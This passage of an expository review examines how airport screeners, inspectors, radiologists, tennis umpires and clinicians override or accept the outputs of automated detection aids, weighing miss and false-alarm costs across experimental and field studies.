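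By contrast, screeners often overrode the system when it put no frame around a complete bomb. Across the three systems they found 79–88% of complete bombs, even though one system framed only 21% of explosives. If they followed every true alarm from that system, they must still have found at least 73% of the complete bombs it left unframed. These overrides were both cautious and correct. Trained screeners can recognise the components of a bomb, and they were confident in these decisions. The same people therefore overrode the system in both directions, and what they could see in the image seems to have mattered more than any general preference for caution.

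### When the bomb is hard to see

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) hid complete bombs inside laptops and other electrical devices, such as kettles. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays without a detection system, a second saw them in trays with the system, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the system. The researchers analysed data from 98 screeners. The system framed 75% of the bombs and wrongly framed something in 9% of the images without a bomb.

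When the devices were in trays, the system helped screeners find more bombs. When they were inside bags, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs. Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the system had not framed, which is the opposite of what a habit of cautious overrides would produce. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to relying too much on the absence of an alarm.

The finding rests on only four unframed bombs per screener, out of 16 images with a bomb. Screeners may also have missed a bomb in a kettle in a suitcase because it was nearly invisible, not because the system didn't frame it. The best way to tell would be to have other screeners search the same bags without the system, but the group without it saw devices only in trays.

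### Alarms in the wrong place

An alarm can also draw attention away from the real threat. An explosives detection system may draw a frame around a harmless object in a bag with a knife elsewhere in it. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) calls this error a miscue. A screener who checks the frame and correctly decides that there is no explosive may then clear the bag without finding the knife.

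The experiment used 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The system looked only for explosives. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and also drew 32 wrong frames, so 60% of its alarms were correct. The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong frames appeared:

- For one group, all 32 were on images without any prohibited item.
- For another, 16 were on images with a gun and 16 on images with a knife, always in the wrong place.
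- For the remaining group, 16 were on images without a prohibited item, eight on images with a gun and eight on images with a knife.

The researchers told the screeners how often the system detected bombs and raised false alarms, and explained that it might put a frame in the wrong place on a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. The screeners then practised on 66 images with feedback. In the test they had 15 seconds per image, as at many airports, and had to click on the suspicious object before they could reject a bag. The researchers analysed results from 99 of the 112 screeners, excluding those who had found unusually few threats or hadn't finished.

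Both groups that saw misplaced frames found fewer knives than the group that saw only ordinary false alarms, by about 8 percentage points. The differences were smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. The groups took about equally long to decide, so screeners who saw misplaced frames don't seem to have made up for the distraction by searching longer. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced frame leads people to stop searching too early, but they had no eye-tracking data to confirm this.

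In these cases the system was wrong about the explosive, but "high-risk" was still the right class for the bag. A screener who followed every alarm would have sent the bag to a secondary search, where someone might have found the knife. The professionals lost this accidental protection because they were good at recognising wrong alarms. They acted on correct alarms far more often than on incorrect ones, and they dismissed wrong frames most readily in the group where all the wrong frames were misplaced. But all three groups gave the system about the same trust rating, around 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

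The three groups of screeners found 90–93% of the bombs, although the system framed only 75%. Even if they followed every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the unframed bombs. Their false-alarm rate was no higher than the system's 7%, so they can't have been rejecting unframed bags indiscriminately. The bombs in this experiment weren't hidden inside electrical devices, which probably explains why screeners found most of the unframed ones but missed most of them in 2022.

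### Professional screeners and novices

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test of cautious overrides by experts. In the experiment, 30 certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in greyscale images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that displayed either an alarm or the words "No target". They could switch the aid off, and three of the 15 screeners who had it never used it. The rates below for responses to the aid are from the other 12 screeners and from 15 students.

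| | Screeners | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrode "No target" | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| Dismissed an alarm | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| False-alarm rate of those without the aid | about 6% | about 11% |
| d′ of those with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |

(The false-alarm rates without the aid follow from the average d′ and criterion of each group.)

The experts overrode "No target" a third as often as the student novices did. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to follow the aid more closely than the experts. The result counts against the idea that people who become experts in a dangerous task develop a habit of choosing the high-risk class.

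The experts did not necessarily trust the aid more. Their trust ratings were about the same as the students', and among the experts these ratings had no relationship with how often they accepted "No target". An expert who can see that a bag is harmless will agree with a correct "No target" whether or not they trust the aid. The students' overrides may likewise have had little to do with the aid, because students without it raised false alarms on harmless bags at almost the same rate, perhaps by mistaking objects such as hairdryers for guns.

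The aid did make both groups more cautious in another way, by making them more willing to answer "target". The average criterion was 0.43 for screeners without the aid and 0.17 for those with it. For students, it was 0.63 without the aid and 0.30 with it. (The paper's discussion describes this as fewer "target" answers, but by its own formula a lower criterion means more.) Since screeners with the aid seldom overrode "No target", their extra caution must have come mainly from answering "target" when the aid had already done so.

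The experiment can't show how well experts catch a classifier's misses, because the aid never missed a target. This meant that every cautious override was a false alarm, but the researchers had told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail. Guns and knives were also fairly easy for professionals to recognise. If the aid had missed some well-hidden explosives, the number and value of the overrides could have been quite different.

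### Rare targets and projected threats

Threats were far more common in all these experiments than in real baggage, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe this low-prevalence effect as a shift in how people respond, meaning that their criterion rises and they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

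Screeners can be right to adopt a higher criterion when threats are rare. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If half of all bags contain a threat, the criterion that minimises expected cost catches 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 69% of the harmless bags. If 2% contain a threat, the best criterion catches only 71% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 7% of the harmless bags. The screener misses a much larger share of the threats in the second case, but is making equally good decisions. Raising the criterion beyond this optimum is a mistake, and screeners may do so when they almost never see a real threat and get no feedback about the ones they miss.

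Airports counter the effect with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of real bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Screeners then learn whether they detected the projected item. At many airports, screeners who detect too few must retrain and pass a test before they can work again, so missing even a fictional threat has personal consequences. Both these consequences and the higher base rate should lower the criterion.

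The method works less well if screeners can tell that an image is artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in trays of loose items than in bags. Screeners who learn to look for artefacts could score well on projected threats and still miss real ones.

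The base rate also affects how to read the experiments. In the 2022 study with electrical devices, about one in 85 unframed images contained a bomb. If screeners had treated these as real bags and a missed bomb as more than 84 times as bad as a needless search, they should have sent every one to be searched. They clearly didn't, probably because they brought a criterion from a job in which searching every bag would be unworkable. Their criterion may be even higher at work, where threats are rarer. Huegli and colleagues therefore expect misplaced frames to do more harm at a real checkpoint than in their experiment.

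### Inspecting chocolate

Errors in industrial inspection often have less severe consequences than errors in security screening. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments with 30 people each. Participants looked for damaged bars in pictures of a chocolate mould with 81 bars, and had to discard moulds with a fault and pass those without. The researchers left the costs of errors implicit, and the participants came from a university's volunteer pool, so they weren't trained inspectors.

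Before each picture, a simulated AI labelled the chocolate "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, participants also saw a red box around the supposed fault whenever the label was "faulty". The first experiment mixed easy and difficult faults. The second used only fractures, the most difficult kind, and had these error rates:

| AI's output | Errors with the label alone | Errors with label and box |
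| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct "faulty", box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Correct "faulty", box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Wrong "okay" | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correct "okay" | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Wrong "faulty" | 9.5% | 6.7% |

(The first two rows describe the same situation for people who saw only the label, because they saw no box.)

With the label alone, participants missed 43.1% of the faults that the AI had missed. Most of these misses were due to the difficulty of the task. Participants also missed about a third of the faults that the AI had correctly labelled "faulty", so the wrong "okay" added only about 10 percentage points. In the first experiment, they missed 23.3% of faults after a wrong "okay" and 19.3% after a correct "faulty". The boxes seemed to make people miss more faults after a wrong "okay", but these differences could easily be chance in both experiments.

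Participants were good at choosing when to override "okay". In the second experiment, each participant saw the label "okay" without boxes 50 times, and it was wrong 15 times. On average, they overrode it about eight or nine times when it was wrong and once when it was right, so about nine out of ten cautious overrides caught a real fault. This proportion was high partly because 30% of the AI's "okay" labels were wrong. In the pipeline example, where one "safe" output in 442 is wrong, people with the same eyesight and habits would raise about 22 false alarms for each leak they caught.

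Participants did much worse with the label "faulty". Of every 100 moulds labelled faulty, 85 had a fault. Participants passed about 41 of the 100 as okay, and 27 of those 41 were faulty. So a mould they had searched without finding a fault was still about twice as likely to be faulty as intact. Even someone who thought a missed fault was only half as bad as a discarded good mould should have accepted the label. The researchers hadn't told participants how accurate the AI was, which may explain some of these errors. But the participants, like the airport screeners with bare explosives, seem to have wanted to see the hazard themselves before acting on an alarm.

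The boxes greatly improved performance when they were in the right place and greatly worsened it when they weren't. Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when a box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when they saw only the label. Their gaze landed on the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. This supports Huegli and colleagues' explanation for the missed knives, although chocolate moulds are much less cluttered than suitcases.

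The eye movements also show that poor searching doesn't explain every miss. After a wrong "okay" without boxes, participants looked at the fault in about 69% of trials but reported it in only 57%, so in at least 12% they looked at a fracture and still passed the mould. They may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed something and decided it wasn't a fault. A more cautious criterion would help only in the second case.

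### Overrides when both errors cost the same

People may override a classifier too often for reasons other than unequal error costs. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) made the costs explicit and equal. In a simulated factory, 80 students used the length of bars on a screen to judge whether products were faulty. They gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each error of either kind, and each point was a ticket in a small lottery.

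Half of the students had an aid with a d′ of 2.6, whose "pass" and "sort out" recommendations were each right 90% of the time. The others had an aid with a d′ of 1.05, which was right 70% of the time. The researchers adjusted the task so that an unaided person's ability would be between those of the two aids. Half of all products were faulty, so a student with the better aid should have overridden "pass" only when the bar was at least nine times as likely to come from a faulty product as from an intact one.

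Students made too little use of the better aid, even though a miss cost them no more money than a false alarm. They used it more when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They also used the poorer aid, even when they got this feedback, which Wiczorek and Meyer hadn't expected. Students with the better aid reported about as much confidence in their own decisions as trust in the aid, although the aid was more accurate. Overconfidence might explain why they underused it, but their confidence didn't predict how much they relied on it. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate and share the work without settling who is responsible for what.

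Their measure of reliance is useful for studying caution. They recorded each student's criterion when working alone and then measured how far it rose after a "pass" recommendation, so a student who was already cautious or made many mistakes would not be mistaken for one who distrusted the aid. A similar measure for each of the airport screeners and students in 2019 would have shown how much of their behaviour was a reaction to "No target".

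### A missed person on the railway

How bad a miss seems can vary from case to case. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments with 33 laypeople each. Participants saw pictures taken beside railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They had no control over a train and couldn't override the AI, so the experiments measured how they judged its errors, not how they would have acted on its output.

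In one experiment, people gave an average rating of 95 to sequences of pictures in which the AI made no errors, 79 to sequences in which it highlighted an object as a person, and 65 to sequences in which it missed someone. They therefore judged misses more harshly than false alarms overall, as one would expect if they thought hitting someone was worse than braking for nothing.

The difference depended on where the missed person was. The average rating after a miss was 38 if the person was on the track less than 40 metres from the train, and 80 if the person was clear of the track and more than 80 metres away. When an error involved someone or something beside the track, people rated misses lower than false alarms at distances under 40 metres, and about the same at greater distances.

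Participants judged the danger even though the instructions made clear that the AI could only detect people, not assess risk. This may be unfair to the AI, but it is a sensible way to judge the cost of an error. The costs were again implicit. Nobody put a value on a collision or a delay, but participants could see in each picture what a miss might lead to, and they didn't treat every miss as a disaster. If operators judge costs in the same way, they should override a "safe" output more readily when someone is on the track than when someone is standing in a distant field.

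Müller chose the pictures from existing railway recordings and didn't vary position separately from other features, so the effect of position could partly reflect visibility. People close to the train are larger and easier to see, and participants judged the AI more harshly for missing someone obvious. But visibility can't easily explain the whole effect, since people on the track mattered more than people beside it at the same distance. Railway professionals might also judge differently, because train drivers consider what a person is doing and might do next, while these participants mostly mentioned where the person was.

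### Alarms in a simulated control room

Chemical plant operators have to respond to alarms while the process keeps changing. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. Their backgrounds were more relevant to the task than those of the participants who inspected chocolate, but few could count as experienced operators.

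The researchers divided the operators into four groups. The first had the standard alarms. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had AI support as well. Each operator dealt with three faults, two of which involved a tank losing pressure. In the third and most difficult, a cooling system failed and set off many alarms, and the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

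Filtering the alarms made little difference when there were few of them. During the alarm flood, operators with filtered alarms were more likely to keep the reactor temperature below the critical level (p = 0.034). This was one of about 30 comparisons between the two groups, so it could be a chance result. It would fit the idea that false or unimportant alarms take time to check and also distract operators from the alarm that matters.

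The experiment doesn't measure cautious overrides, because the researchers recorded how quickly and accurately people responded, not whether they disagreed with a "safe" output. The alarms mostly indicated that a reading had crossed a limit. The researchers also counted how many alarms each operator acknowledged, but an operator can press the button to acknowledge an alarm without acting on it. Operators with filtered alarms acknowledged more of them during the flood, but they may not have acted on more.

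Amazu and colleagues didn't vary the costs of errors, but they ranked the outcomes of each fault. For the two pressure faults, the scale ran from 1 for a safe outcome to 5 for an implosion of the tank. An emergency shutdown scored 4, worse than letting air into the tank (3), so an operator who shut the plant down at the first sign of trouble would have received one of the worst possible scores. Stopping the plant may be the cautious choice in a control room, as opening a bag is in airport screening, but an operator who hesitates to do it isn't necessarily underestimating the hazard.

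## Records of decisions in clinics and in professional tennis

A radiologist who overlooks a cancer at work sends a woman home untreated, and she, her lawyer or a colleague may later trace the error to that radiologist. Errors in an experiment don't have these consequences, so records of real decisions are needed to show how cautious experts are when they do. For many of these decisions, however, nobody ever learns whether the expert was right.

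### Outcomes that nobody learns

A pipeline company that sends a crew to a suspected leak finds out whether there was one. If the controller accepts a "safe" output, the company usually learns of a leak only if it later becomes apparent. In the 10,000 cases, the expert with a d′ of 2 who minimises social cost acts on 171 of the classifier's 180 true alarms and catches 6 more leaks by overriding "safe" outputs. The expert labels the other 23 leaks safe. If the company never discovered any of them, its records would show 177 leaks and no misses, a hit rate of 100% instead of the true 88.5%.

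In other settings, the cautious action makes it hard to find out whether caution was needed. If a patient with a suspected infection takes antibiotics and recovers, it may be impossible to tell whether the infection was there. The record then shows misses but not false alarms.

Sometimes researchers know the truth for every patient in a sample only because the sample excludes many of the people on whom doctors acted. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists with an AI at judging from CT scans how deeply a rectal tumour had grown. Pathologists then examined the tumours after surgery. The radiologists made eight errors in 46 patients, and seven put the tumour at too advanced a stage, compared with four of the AI's nine errors. Tsai and colleagues think the radiologists were being cautious. With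 so few errors, the difference could easily be chance, and none of the radiologists' errors was an override because they hadn't seen the AI's output. The sample leaves out anyone who had chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery, since that treatment can change the stage. Doctors use the stage on the scan to decide who gets such treatment, so many patients with the most worrying scans are probably missing.

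### How much radiologists mind missing pneumonia

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimated radiologists' caution from incomplete records. They studied 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read, without AI, for the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. A case counted as a miss if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days. Nobody could tell how many of the patients who were diagnosed at the first visit, and usually given antibiotics, really had pneumonia.

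Comparing radiologists is fair only if they see similar patients. The hospitals usually gave each X-ray to whoever was on call, so among patients who came to the same place at similar times, the choice of radiologist was close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics predicted well whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but very poorly whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed pneumonia often. Some imbalance remained, so the researchers repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 local units, where the imbalance was negligible. The main result was stronger there.

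Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how much they minded a miss, the more cautious ones would diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague with comparable patients, and still misses more cases, must therefore be less skilled.

To measure skill and caution separately, Chan and colleagues needed the share of patients who had pneumonia. Near-random assignment makes this share about the same for every radiologist. They used a model to estimate it at 5.1%, after excluding X-rays that were clearly for something else, such as a broken rib. A roughly typical radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 106 of every 1,000 patients and misses 10 who have it. Of the 51 patients with pneumonia, this radiologist catches 41, so the other 65 diagnoses are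 false alarms. The hit rate is about 80% and the false-alarm rate about 7%.

As with d′ and the criterion, these two rates determine how well the radiologist separates the sick from the healthy and how much evidence the radiologist requires. The radiologist is indifferent between the two choices for patients right at the cutoff. In Chan and colleagues' model, those patients have about a 14% chance of pneumonia, so the radiologist acts as if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm.

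The average cost ratio across radiologists was 6.71, which corresponds to a threshold of 13%. The ratio was 5.60 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 7.91 for one at the 90th. Radiologists therefore lean moderately towards the high-risk class, and they differ in this much less than their diagnosis rates might suggest.

The estimate depends on the model, and the equal-width bell-curve model would give the same typical radiologist a ratio of about 9 instead of 6. The method also attributes every shift in the cutoff to costs, even one caused by a radiologist's mistaken belief about their own skill. The ratio reflects the costs radiologists act on, including any private ones such as fear of a lawsuit. The treating physician also has a say in each diagnosis, so the ratio describes the radiologist's influence on a joint decision.

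### Why less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients

A radiologist who diagnoses many patients may be less skilled rather than unusually afraid of missing a case. The table applies Chan and colleagues' formula to three radiologists who have the same cost ratio, 6.71, but differ in skill. Skill is the correlation between what a radiologist perceives in the X-ray and the patient's true condition. The three skill levels are the 10th percentile, the average and the 90th percentile.

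| Skill | Diagnosed, per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 118 | 82 | 15 |
| 0.85 | 110 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.93 | 95 | 49 | 5 |

All three diagnose a patient when the probability of pneumonia is above 13%. A highly skilled radiologist can often tell that a faint shadow is harmless, which brings the probability below 13%. The least skilled one can't rule pneumonia out and so diagnoses more of these patients. In the terms used earlier, the less skilled radiologist has a lower criterion but the same cost-minimising threshold. As in the records, the radiologist in the table who diagnoses the most patients also misses the most cases.

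Chan and colleagues estimate that if all radiologists were equally skilled, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. They also simulated rules that make every radiologist require the same amount of evidence for a diagnosis. When misses and false alarms were weighted as the radiologists weight them on average, even the best such rule did more harm than good, because the extra misses outweighed the false alarms it prevented.

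Low skill doesn't always justify more caution. Someone who learned nothing from X-rays would put every patient's risk at 5.1%, below the 13% threshold, and should diagnose nobody. A weak expert is in a similar position when a good classifier's "safe" output makes the hazard very unlikely. In the pipeline example, an expert with a d′ of 1 should override only one or two "safe" outputs, compared with 54 for the expert with a d′ of 2. Low skill can therefore justify extra caution by radiologists who work alone, as Chan and colleagues' result shows, but it doesn't justify an organisation's least able controllers overriding the classifier most often.

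### Caution at work and in tests

The cost ratio of 6.71 is about three times the ratio of 2 that Agarwal and colleagues found for the median radiologist in their simulated reading task. Real stakes could explain the gap, as could differences in disease and method.

Mammograms allow a closer comparison, because radiologists read the same images in both settings. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had flagged 34% of them as suspicious. In a test without AI, radiologists flagged 59%:

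| | Ordinary screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| Healthy women flagged | 4% | 33% | 15% |

The radiologists in the test look much more cautious only until we account for how common cancer was. Half of the women in the test had cancer, and the right criterion is far lower at that rate. If about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer in ordinary screening, then under the bell-curve model the radiologists' flags there imply that missing a cancer is about 40 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. The flags in the test imply a ratio of only 1.5. With a ratio of 40, the radiologists should have flagged nearly every image in the test.

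This rough calculation shows how a test can make experts look more cautious by one measure and less cautious by another. Like the airport screeners, these radiologists probably started with the criterion they use in their daily work and only partly adjusted it to the test. A cost ratio estimated from a test with many hazards may therefore be much too low for the same experts at work.

Seeing the AI's output made the radiologists in the test less cautious. They flagged 46% of the images instead of 59%, and missed one more cancer for every three false alarms they avoided. At the lower cancer rate of ordinary screening, the same change in error rates would avoid about 480 false alarms for each additional cancer missed.

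### Overrides in German breast screening

The best field evidence on overrides in both directions comes from Germany's breast screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use an AI system. The system's maker, Vara, took part in the study.

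Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for more tests. The AI tags the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" before the radiologist opens them. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which the radiologist first reads without help. If the radiologist judges the images unsuspicious, the AI shows a warning with the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist can accept or reject the warning.

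Sending an examination that the AI labelled "normal" to the consensus conference is a cautious override, and rejecting a safety-net warning is a dismissed alarm. The table includes a comparison group of women for whom neither radiologist used the AI viewer, although the AI had classified their images.

| | "Normal", with AI viewer | "Normal", without AI viewer | Safety-net warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
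| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 | 2,233 |
| Referred, or warning accepted | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) | 1,077 (48%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 204 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 46 | 2.7 |

These radiologists accepted about 95% of the AI's "normal" classifications and rejected slightly more than half of its warnings, so they were not simply choosing the high-risk class every time. The rejections are striking because accepting a warning led only to a discussion with colleagues, not an immediate recall.

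The "normal" tag also seems to have had little effect on referrals, since their rate was almost the same with and without the viewer. In these raw figures, recalls after a "normal" tag were slightly more common with the viewer (1.2%) than without it (1.1%), although Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may discourage needless recalls. The tag may have led radiologists to spend less time looking. They spent a median of 16 seconds on "normal" examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, but images with nothing suspicious in them are quicker to read anyway.

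Women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The tags were visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, so they may have already seen the tag for some cases in the comparison group. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer. Some of the 8,032 referrals must therefore have come from a radiologist who was not using it, and those are weaker examples of a cautious override. The main results adjust for who read the images and for the AI's classification, but the override counts do not.

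The cautious overrides led radiologists to recall 1,885 women without cancer and find 20 cancers, or about 94 needless recalls for each cancer. If needless recalls were the only harm, the overrides as a whole would be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. The 8,032 discussions also took time, which raises this threshold. Most of the needless recalls were fairly mild, as only 82 of the women had a biopsy. Accepting safety-net warnings had a much better ratio, with fewer than two needless recalls per cancer.

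Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Recalls in the AI group would have fallen from 37.4 to 32.6 per 1,000 women. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, but screening would have missed the cancers that radiologists found in 20 women. Those women might object to this trade, even if a programme judged only by its numbers of recalls and detected cancers might accept it.

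According to the paper, the safety net helped detect 204 cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. The true number may be slightly lower, because the other radiologist could have referred some of these women anyway. But the adjusted detection rate rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the warnings could account for most of the rise.

### The cancers behind rejected warnings

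When the study appeared, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. The radiologists also referred some "normal" examinations to a consensus conference, and one in 402 of those led to a cancer diagnosis. If a chance that small justifies a conference, rejecting the warnings was right only if fewer than three of the 1,156 women had cancer. Almost one in five of the women whose warnings were accepted had cancer. The radiologists would therefore have needed to be very good at recognizing false warnings, unless their colleagues independently referred the same women.

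The record also omits cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. These may be found when a woman notices symptoms or attends her next screening. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for them after two to three years. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes researchers who make the same point about other mammograms, where an AI alarm may count as false only because the human readers disagreed with it. Longer follow-up may show that some of these alarms were right.

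Sweden's MASAI trial shows how such follow-up can work. According to Lund University, the AI's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading, then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so the AI-supported system did not miss noticeably more cancers.

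Counting interval cancers captures many misses, whatever the radiologists decided, but a total for each group can't show whether a particular override was wise. To judge that, a screening programme would have to link each later cancer to the AI's output and the radiologists' response.

### Tennis umpires under review

In professional tennis, by contrast, almost every call can be checked against camera recordings. The Hawk-Eye system uses them to reconstruct where each ball bounced, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call. A large screen then shows Hawk-Eye's result to the stadium, and a wrong call is reversed immediately. Hawk-Eye also recorded bounces at some tournaments before challenges were introduced.

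Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used these recordings to compare umpires' initial calls in 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. Balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line produced these errors:

| Per 100 calls | Without review | With review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Wrong "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 |
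| All wrong calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |

Umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but after adjusting for differences between matches, the drop was 1.1 percentage points and could be due to chance. The shift towards calling balls "in" is clearer. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls equally close on the inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The contrast between the two sides of the line was statistically significant in the full sample. It was smaller and no longer significant when Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review.

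They attribute this to a wrong "out" call being more awkward to reverse. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, reversing the call settles the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether the player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision too, in front of the crowd.

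An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024), estimated that under review, umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls. The estimate comes from a model in which umpires have limited attention and dislike being overruled. The 2026 version no longer includes the estimate, which is best taken as an illustration of the size of the shift.

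Changes within matches support the explanation. After a reversal, umpires became less likely to make the kind of close call that Hawk-Eye had just corrected, and they seem to have reacted more strongly after a wrong "out". They also can't simply have been minimising reversals, because review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, which would have given them more reason to avoid calling "in". Another possible cause is learning, since umpires tended to call close balls "out" before review and may have discovered this bias through Hawk-Eye.

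The study shows that accountability can move experts' criterion without making them less accurate, and that the direction depends on which error is more painful for the person who makes it. Almog and colleagues calculate that, compared with umpires who had not changed their calls, the shift left 0.39 more uncorrected wrong "in" calls and 1.57 fewer uncorrected wrong "out" calls per 100. This is an improvement if the two errors are equally bad, but a loss if a wrong "in" is more than about four times as bad. In the pipeline, where one error is 20 times as bad as the other, a similar shift towards the worse error would be a clear loss, even though there would be fewer errors in total.

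However, calling lines differs from safety monitoring because nobody gets hurt, neither call is more cautious than the other, and about half of close balls are out, whereas hazards are rare. Umpires also make their call before they see Hawk-Eye's result, so, unlike a pipeline controller, they have no "safe" output to override. The closest parallel would be a company that publicly reviews every shutdown but quietly corrects missed leaks, which might teach its controllers to leave the pipeline running.

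## Interviews and incident reports from monitoring work

Records of decisions rarely include the expert's reasons, so some researchers ask for them. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed nine cardiologists, two doctors training in cardiology and 20 heart patients in the Netherlands about ARGUS. This AI system uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease in people with chest complaints. The people interviewed in 2020 and 2021 were prospective users, so they described what they expected to do, which may differ from what they would do with a real patient.

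Two of the 11 clinicians and three of the patients said that a doctor's intuition could be a reason to overrule the system. One clinician said they would always overrule it if they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. One patient described a cautious override, saying that the doctor should have the final say if the algorithm classifies a scan as unnecessary and the doctor disagrees. These counts come from open conversations, so the other nine clinicians may simply not have brought up intuition.

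Reassurance came up more often. Seven clinicians and ten patients thought that people with symptoms might want a scan even if the system found disease unlikely, and four clinicians said doctors should accommodate this, with extra tests if necessary. A doctor can order a scan for this reason without doubting the AI. If a clear scan calms a worried patient, that benefit offsets part of the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs 20 units, a false alarm costs 1 and the reassurance is worth half a unit. The cost-minimising threshold then falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. This applies only if the scan does reassure the patient, and one clinician asks patients beforehand whether it would.

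Five clinicians doubted that they would have time for ARGUS in routine practice and suggested using it only when they were uncertain. One would skip it for an obese smoker with diabetes and for a very young patient at clearly low risk. If doctors used ARGUS this way, any later record of overrides would consist mostly of difficult cases, and the override rate would be weak evidence of how they treat an ordinary "safe" output.

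Drogt and colleagues also warn against trusting intuition too much. Some cardiologists said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own view, but doctors often think of coronary disease as a male condition. Three of the women interviewed had had symptoms of heart or vascular disease that doctors failed to recognise. A doctor with this bias would too readily accept a "safe" output for a woman or dismiss an alarm about her.

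### A rule for doubtful aircraft parts

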